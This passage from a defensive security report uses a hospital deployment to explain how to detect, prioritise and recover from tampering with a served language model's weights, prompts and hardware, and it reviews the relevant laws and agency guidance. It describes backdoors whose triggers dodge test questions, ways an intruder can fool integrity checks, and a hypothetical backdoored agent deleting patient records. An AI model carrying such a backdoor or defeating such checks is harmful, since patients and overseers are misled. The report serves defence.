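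On the hospital's server, the cached numbers would have to travel from the GPU to the processor for every check. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) gives 32 GB/s as the speed of a current connection of this type. The hospital's 2,000-token prompt takes up 0.66 GB in the cache, so the transfer would take about 20 milliseconds per request, and 50 requests a second would fill the connection. Hashing the cached numbers on the GPU would avoid this transfer.

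The vLLM maintainers declined Yamamoto and Matsuura's patch because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. The hospital could instead recompute the cached prompt after a fixed number of requests. This limits how many patients an altered block can affect, but it doesn't detect the alteration.

### Asking questions with known answers

If tampering alters 1% of answers, one test question has a 99% chance of missing it. The chance that *n* independent questions all miss it is 0.99^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered answer, the hospital needs:

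1 − 0.99^n ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The hospital therefore needs 299 questions. Asking them one after another, at five seconds each, takes about 25 minutes. If tampering alters only 0.1% of answers, the hospital needs 2,995 questions, which take just over four hours.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent and resemble what patients ask. Asking about a double dose in 299 slightly different ways would be little better than asking once. The hospital also has to recognise an altered answer. This is easier if the model always picks the most probable token during the test, because the same question should then give the same text, although small numerical differences can occasionally change it.

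The calculation doesn't work for a backdoor whose secret trigger isn't in any of the questions. Such a backdoor may change none of the test answers, in which case a million questions would be no more likely to detect it than 299.

Small changes to a model may not alter its text, because the most probable token often stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a more sensitive test that compares the probabilities the model assigns to tokens and can detect a single step of extra training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a low-cost test for customers without special access, and lists system prompt edits among the changes a service may undergo.

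These methods are useful for the hosted model that writes some of the discharge letters, because the hospital can't hash that model's weights. But only some services return token probabilities, and an alarm doesn't identify the cause. It can also go off when a provider changes its software or hardware, or updates the model to block new jailbreaks.

### Comparing two copies of the model

The hospital can also replay real requests on a second copy of the model and compare the answers. Unlike a fixed set of questions, real requests may contain the trigger for a backdoor. The second copy has to load from a separately guarded file, or both copies could contain the same change.

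Two unaltered copies of a model can also produce different outputs. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) explains that identical output requires the same random seed, software and type of GPU. *DiFR* (2025) describes how to replay answers on a trusted copy despite small numerical differences, and includes a case study of outside companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B.

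Replaying every request could nearly double the hospital's GPU costs, so it may replay only a random sample. If it replays 1% of requests, 299 triggered requests have to arrive before it has a 95% chance of replaying at least one. If it replays 10%, the number falls to 29. The hospital has to weigh the cost of more GPUs against the number of patients who might get a dangerous answer before it replays a triggered request.

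### Watching hardware signals

Hardware signals can reveal an attack before anyone sees a wrong answer. A sudden rise in ECC errors may indicate a Rowhammer attack, though a failing chip can also cause these errors. ECC doesn't detect new weights that an attacker writes through altered page tables or DMA.

A report of blocked DMA shows that a device tried to reach memory outside its permitted area, but no report appears if loose IOMMU settings allow the access. Firmware measurements taken when the server starts reveal altered firmware, but not a later intrusion.

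On a rented server, many of these signals go only to the cloud company. The hospital's contract should require the company to send alerts quickly, and someone at the hospital has to be available to act on them at night.

### Why a compromised server can pass its own checks

An intruder with administrator rights can replace the checking program with one that always reports a match. Gan and Ghodsi avoid this problem by assuming that the machine running their program is secure.

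The hospital could send the server a new random number for each check and ask for a hash of that number together with the weights. The intruder then can't reuse an old hash, but they can calculate the correct hash from a clean copy of the model. A time limit might expose them if they had to fetch the whole copy, because moving 70 GB from host memory at 32 GB/s takes more than two seconds.

But an intruder who has changed only ten neurons, as in the Microsoft demonstration, needs to keep only those neurons' original weights, about 0.25 MB, rather than the whole copy. Substituting them during the hash calculation would add too little time to exceed the limit.

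Confidential computing could isolate the checking program from the intruder, despite the weaknesses in attestation. Spoczynski and Melara plan to combine their GPU hashing with Intel's version of confidential computing, but they say tamper-proof verification will need future hardware. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes using cryptography to verify a model's calculations even if an attacker has tampered with its weights, intermediate results or prompts.

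Checks run from outside the server are harder to fool. An intruder who recognises the hospital's test questions could still send them to a clean copy of the model, so the hospital should vary the questions and mix them with ordinary requests. Replays have a further advantage if the application records each answer and selects which ones to replay afterwards, because the intruder then has to answer every patient without knowing which answers the hospital will check.

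### Checking from a separate device

NVIDIA argues that an intruder who takes over a server can turn off the security software running on it. Its alternative, DOCA Argus, runs on a BlueField DPU and uses DMA to read selected parts of the server's memory. It identifies the running programs, compares their SHA-256 hashes with a list of approved ones, and raises an alert about unknown programs or unusual network connections. A related product, DOCA Vault, uses the DPU to check requests for stored files, so it could stop an intruder with administrator rights from overwriting the weights on disk.

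NVIDIA claims that attackers can't tamper with or bypass the policies its DPU enforces, and that Argus doesn't slow AI programs down. NVIDIA's description covers programs and host memory but does not mention hashing the weights in GPU memory. Argus might therefore detect the program that an intruder used to alter the weights, but apparently not the altered weights themselves. Argus also relies on a map of how Linux arranges its data in memory, and an intruder who controls the operating system might falsify that data.

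The Open Agent Safety Platform that NVIDIA announced in September 2026 also uses its DPUs. According to Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries*, a program called OpenShell restricts the files, networks and tools an agent can use, while Sentry (unrelated to Gan and Ghodsi's program) monitors the agent from a BlueField-4 DPU. NVIDIA says Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds if it tries to cross a boundary. By October, NVIDIA had included both programs in a wider design for companies, and the banks BBVA and Santander were exploring it, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026).

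Sentry might stop a backdoored agent from downloading a script from an unapproved website. It probably wouldn't stop the hospital's model from recommending a wrong dose in a discharge letter, because writing the letter is a permitted action. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* says more generally that Sentry enforces preset boundaries and can't prevent all harmful behaviour.

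Attackers can also get in through the DPU, as Eclypsium's demonstration showed. Argus needs DMA access to the server's memory, which strict IOMMU settings would otherwise block. If the cloud company gives Argus access to all of that memory, an intruder who takes over the DPU gets the same access. An IOMMU can allow a device to read memory but not write to it, so the hospital should ask whether Argus works with that restriction. Something other than the DPU also has to check the DPU's firmware.

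For the hospital, replaying answers on a machine it controls is probably a better first investment. Argus could then help explain how an intruder got in.

### Recovering after an alarm

If the hash of the weights in GPU memory no longer matches the reference, the hospital should stop sending requests to that server and disconnect it from the network, but leave the power on so that the memory keeps its contents. A second server can take over once it has passed the same checks. If it fails them, staff have to write the discharge letters themselves, and the website should direct patients to a nurse.

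Next, investigators copy the evidence to storage that the server can't overwrite. They need the weights from GPU memory, the prompt and chat template in use, the memory-error counts, and the logs from the server, BMC and DPU. The cloud company has to supply some of these. An intruder may have falsified anything that comes from the server itself, so logs already stored elsewhere are more reliable.

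On another machine, investigators compare the stored file with the signed copy, and the weights from memory with a clean reference.

| Stored file | Weights from GPU memory | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A few bits differ | A memory fault, accidental or deliberate |
| Altered | Same changes as the file | Someone changed the file before loading |
| Correct | Many weights have precise new values | A program or device wrote to GPU memory |
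| Correct | Correct | A false alarm, or a change to the prompt, template, KV cache or code |

Altered firmware could be behind any of these results, so investigators should check the firmware measurements each time.

If an accidental bit flip is the only problem, reloading the model from a verified file fixes it, because this rewrites every weight and nothing remains that would repeat the change. The hospital should reboot the server first to clear the page cache, which may contain the same error. If an attacker sharing the GPU caused the flip, they could hammer the same weak cell again, so the hospital should also move the model to another GPU.

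LM-Fix can repair up to 50 altered weights per layer without reloading the model. Tahmasivand and colleagues found this more than 100 times as fast as reloading. This would help a small device that has to download its model over a slow connection. The hospital would gain little, because it can reload its 140 GB model in 14 seconds from storage that delivers 10 GB per second. The repair would also use 1.9% to 5% more memory and overwrite evidence that investigators had not yet copied.

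Reloading the model isn't enough if an intruder has altered the firmware. For example, an intruder could change the DPU's firmware so that it rewrites ten neurons whenever a model arrives in GPU memory. The DPU would then alter each new copy just after it loads. Reinstalling the operating system wouldn't help either.

The cloud company therefore has to rebuild the server, starting with the firmware. It installs trusted firmware on the BMC, DPU, mainboard and GPU, and verifies it from outside those devices. It then installs the operating system and drivers, followed by the serving software, the weights, the chat template and the system prompt. If it started with the weights, the altered firmware could change them again or falsify the checks on them. The hospital can avoid the wait by moving to another verified server, but it should make sure that the old one doesn't go to another customer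 before it is rebuilt.

As soon as the hospital isolates the server, it should disable every password, access key and certificate that the intruder could have read there. It should put new ones only on the rebuilt server, because an intruder still on the old server could steal them too. If the prompt-signing key was ever on the old server, staff have to create a new key and sign the approved prompt again.

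Finally, the hospital has to find the patients who may have received altered answers. If the model gives 2,400 answers a day, an hourly check leaves about 100 to review since the last good result, and a daily check up to 2,400. Prompt hashes in the logs can narrow the search if only the prompt changed. If the intruder could have deceived the earlier checks, the review has to go back to the last time the hospital can independently show the model was unaltered.

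Staff can replay the recorded questions on the clean model and compare its answers with the original ones. Using the patients' exact wording preserves any trigger in their messages. A pharmacist should first read the differing answers about doses, then call the patients who received them.

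## Choosing controls for a given deployment

The hospital can't afford every control that might protect its model, and its staff couldn't run them all, so it has to choose. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises organisations securing AI supply chains to base their priorities on their own risk assessment.

### Comparing controls without incident rates

The hospital can ask four questions about each control:

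- How many people have the access that the attack needs, or could easily get it?
- How much harm could the change do before someone stopped it?
- How much of that harm would the control prevent if the attacker knew about it?
- What does it cost in money, speed and staff time?

If the hospital knew how often attacks would succeed, it could combine the answers in one formula:

yearly benefit = successful attacks per year × harm per attack × share of harm prevented

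There appear to be no published incident rates for tampering with deployed models, so the number of successful attacks is unknown. Counting the people with access is only a rough substitute, because some kinds of access allow more than others. Ten thousand patients may be able to send the application a message but need a software flaw to do anything more, while five employees with deployment rights may be able to tamper with the model using those rights alone.

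The hospital can instead calculate how common attacks would have to be for a control to pay for itself:

break-even rate = yearly cost ÷ (harm per attack × share of harm prevented)

Suppose a successful attack would cost the hospital $2 million, and requiring a second person to approve prompt changes would prevent half of that loss. If the hospital makes 200 changes a year and each approval takes 15 minutes of an employee's time at $100 an hour, approvals cost $5,000 a year. They save more than they cost if attacks would otherwise succeed more than once every 200 years on average.

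Now suppose the hospital runs a second copy of the model all day and compares every answer before sending it. On a server that rents for $30 an hour, this costs about $263,000 a year. If it also prevents half the harm, attacks would have to succeed about once every four years to justify the cost.

The $2 million harm figure is a guess, but changing it wouldn't affect which control ranks higher. If the harm were $20 million, both break-even rates would fall by a factor of ten. Approval would rank below the live comparison only if it prevented less than about a fiftieth as much harm.

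Many organisations score each risk from 1 to 5 on several questions and multiply the scores. Scored this way, a control with 4, 4 and 3 gets 48, and one with 5, 3 and 3 gets 45. Changing one of the second control's threes to a four would raise its total to 60 and reverse the order, although nobody can measure a one-point difference. The hospital should use only "low", "medium" and "high", treat similar controls as tied, and start with the cheaper one.

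### An order for the hospital

The list below applies if the hospital runs its full 140 GB model on rented data-centre GPUs and sends some discharge letters to a hosted model through a reseller. An auditor should watch each control work where possible, because a written policy shows only how the control is meant to work.

1. Deny the public application write access to the system prompt, and require two people to approve each change. Every patient can reach the application, and one altered sentence affects every answer. The changes to Grok confirm that people do tamper with prompts. *Evidence:* someone tries to edit the prompt with the application's account, then with only one approval, and both attempts fail.
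2. Pin the model's version, check signed hashes of all its files at every load, and give the GPU servers read-only storage. Fewer people can replace a file than can message the application, but they get exact control that survives a restart. The check adds only a few minutes to each load. *Evidence:* on a test server, the auditor changes one byte of the weights and then one byte of the chat template, and the server refuses to load either.
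3. Buy the hosted model directly from its provider. Researchers have caught routers in live service altering answers, and the hospital loses only a discount. *Evidence:* network records show that the requests go to the provider's own addresses.
4. Log a hash of the prompt with each request, and keep clean copies of the model, template and prompt where the GPU servers can't write. This prevents nothing, so it comes after the cheap barriers. Without it, staff wouldn't know which patients to call or what to restore. *Evidence:* the auditor picks a past date, and staff produce the prompt used that day and rebuild a spare server from the clean copies.
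5. Rent whole servers with ECC on and strict IOMMU settings. The full model needs whole GPUs anyway, so this costs little. It ranks fifth because the evidence for GPU bit-flip attacks comes from laboratories and mostly from other cards. *Evidence:* the settings on every server, and a test in which the IOMMU blocks a forbidden read by the DPU.
6. Put requirements for the BMCs and DPUs in the cloud contract, including an isolated management network, a deadline for updates, and signed firmware measurements at handover. Attackers have exploited a BMC flaw, but few people should be able to reach these devices, and the hospital depends on the cloud company to do the work. *Evidence:* firmware measurements that match the approved list, and update records that meet the deadline.
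7. Hash the weights in GPU memory every hour and replay a tenth of the answers every night. The hash takes about a second, but someone has to investigate every alarm and read the answers that differ. *Evidence:* the auditor changes one weight on a test server without warning and times the response.
8. Pay for confidential computing and two-person access to the servers. They protect against the smallest group, the cloud company's administrators and technicians, and researchers have broken several versions of confidential computing. *Evidence:* the key server refuses a machine running an altered image, and the door logs match the repair orders.

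Much of the top half is ordinary security work. In 2026 the Australian government similarly told its agencies to fix long-neglected security fundamentals and said they didn't need the most advanced AI models for effective defence, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

The live comparison isn't worth its cost for the hospital. Replaying a tenth of the day's 2,400 answers, at five seconds each, takes 20 minutes. Renting a server for one hour a night leaves time to load and check the model as well. That costs about $11,000 a year, and the live version costs 24 times as much. The live version could stop a bad answer before a patient saw it, but harmless numerical differences would also delay good answers.

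The order of controls depends on the deployment. If the hospital moved its 4-bit copy to a shared A6000, any co-tenant could try attacks that researchers have demonstrated on that card. Renting the whole card and turning on ECC should then move up to third place. If the hospital bought its own server, it would have to manage the firmware updates and door locks that it now pays someone else to handle.

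### A company that only calls a model through an API

A company that uses only a hosted model has no weight files to hash or GPUs to inspect. Protecting its stored prompt still comes first, for the same reasons as at the hospital. Removing resellers moves up to second because every request leaves the company's network. The prompt log comes third, along with a daily test using questions with known answers, which is the company's main way to detect a changed model.

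The contract has to replace the controls on files and hardware. An appendix to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) lists security questions for AI vendors. To find out about tampering in particular, the company can ask:

- Who can change the served weights or the provider's hidden system message, and how many people have to approve it?
- Does the provider compare the weights in GPU memory with a signed reference, and how often?
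- How soon would it tell customers about an unauthorized change?

A large provider may refuse to answer a small customer's questions, but the customer can then ask for an independent auditor's report. The auditor must have tested integrity specifically, because a report on confidentiality alone could leave all three questions unanswered.

The last control is a second provider. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that five national cyber agencies advise customers to spread work across several providers, and critical infrastructure operators to keep manual fallbacks. The agencies were concerned with outages and costs, but a second provider also lets a company stop using a model it no longer trusts. It also creates another place where someone could alter the prompt, so the company should send the second provider only test requests until it needs more.

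### A frontier developer facing state attackers

For a developer of the most advanced models, the number of people with access is a poor guide to risk, because an intelligence service can recruit or plant insiders. The possible harm is also much greater, because one altered file could reach every customer.

The developer should therefore start with release approval. Several people from different teams should have to approve each model, and the signing key should be kept outside the build system. The approval rule has to cover executives and AI agents that deploy software. Next, a team with no power to deploy models should trace the hashes from the final training checkpoint to the copies in service, so that an attacker can't succeed by recruiting one engineer.

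Hardware and buildings come third here, not last as they did for the hospital. At this level, the SL5 draft's strict requirements for AI chips are reasonable. So is RAND's design for separated data centres, at least for the models that states would most want to alter. The system prompt still needs the same protections as the hospital's, but these cost a large developer almost nothing.

Scale also makes the live comparison cheaper. A developer with 1,000 servers can use ten of them to check a sample of answers from the rest, which adds about 1% to its costs.

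Developers have published more about theft than about alteration. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it described limits on outgoing network traffic and two-person authorization for access to weights. Only the authorization requirement also does much to prevent tampering. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework base their security levels on the risk of weight theft.

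### What laws require

The US law that deals most directly with tampering is U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the defence authorization act. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires. The framework must cover tampering, theft, insiders and counterfeit parts, and its requirements must be proportional to the risk of theft or tampering.

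The section's definition of a covered system mentions model weights but not system prompts, though "all associated components" could include them. Congress set no deadline for the framework and told the department to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

Section 1513 binds the department now but won't bind contractors until the department writes the framework into its procurement rules and its certification programme for contractors, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains. That may take a while, because the Pentagon suspended the second phase of the certification programme on 13 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The companion section 1512 requires a department-wide AI security policy, and Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) lists model tampering among the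 threats that policy must address.

Vendors already advertise compliance. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) claims that the company's product "satisfies this mandate". A buyer should be sceptical, because section 1513 sets no requirements itself and only requires the department to write them.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This covers a supplier's authorized updates as well as an intruder's changes. Agencies can pass the duty on through contracts. The memorandum gives outsiders no legally enforceable rights, but an API customer could still borrow the idea and require notice before its provider changes the model.

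NSPM-11 leaves the technical details for later. It gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit a strategy with baseline AI security practices for review before publication. It also tells agencies to offer willing AI companies help with vetting staff, testing defences and securing data centres, which would be useful to the frontier developer.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission can fine a provider that fails to do this up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An explanatory passage in the Act mentions leaks, unauthorized release, cyberattacks and theft, but not alteration. A provider could therefore focus mostly on secrecy and still argue that its protection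 was adequate.

The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each training token. By that estimate, training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. The publisher of the hospital's model may therefore have no duty under Article 55, and running the model does not by itself give the hospital one.

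### What agencies advise

NIST SP 800-234, the supercomputer guidance by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), is voluntary for private organisations. Its public draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2025), has useful rules for shared hardware. Only administrators may enter the management zone, and they must use an approved path separate from the users' path. Operators must clear a user's data from a GPU before assigning the GPU to someone else.

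The draft is much weaker on model files. Its main integrity control covers only system software, firmware and system information, and excludes information that users manage, so a cloud company could follow it without checking the weights the hospital uploaded. The draft also calls regular checks of an entire file system infeasible, but the hospital needs to check only one 140 GB folder. None of the adapted controls deals with system prompts.

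NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with agencies from several countries, is for organisations that run AI systems made by someone else, as the hospital does. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) "encourages" these organisations to apply it, so it is voluntary. Its goals include integrity. NSA advises encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys. This mainly protects secrecy, and the hospital's weights are public. Two other recommendations suit the hospital better: backups that nobody can change, and cryptographic checks of every file's origin and integrity, which Pillar Security's *Best practices for securely deploying AI systems* summarises. The guidance predates the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card by more than a year, so its readers need newer advice on GPU memory.

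Several of the same agencies contributed to NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, voluntary supply-chain guidance updated in March 2026. It covers a system's data, model, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the guidance warns about hidden backdoors and about malware in weights. A supply-chain review helps the hospital choose a model and a cloud company, but the hospital also has to check the running model.

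The newest document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant "uninstructed" actions. Its title could mislead someone looking for help with tampering, because the definition excludes anything that an adversary directed an agent to do. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the actions of a deliberately backdoored model therefore don't count as uninstructed. If an intruder's backdoor made a hospital agent delete patient records, the hospital could still use the document's advice on keeping evidence and securing monitors, but would have to treat the case as an ordinary cyberattack.
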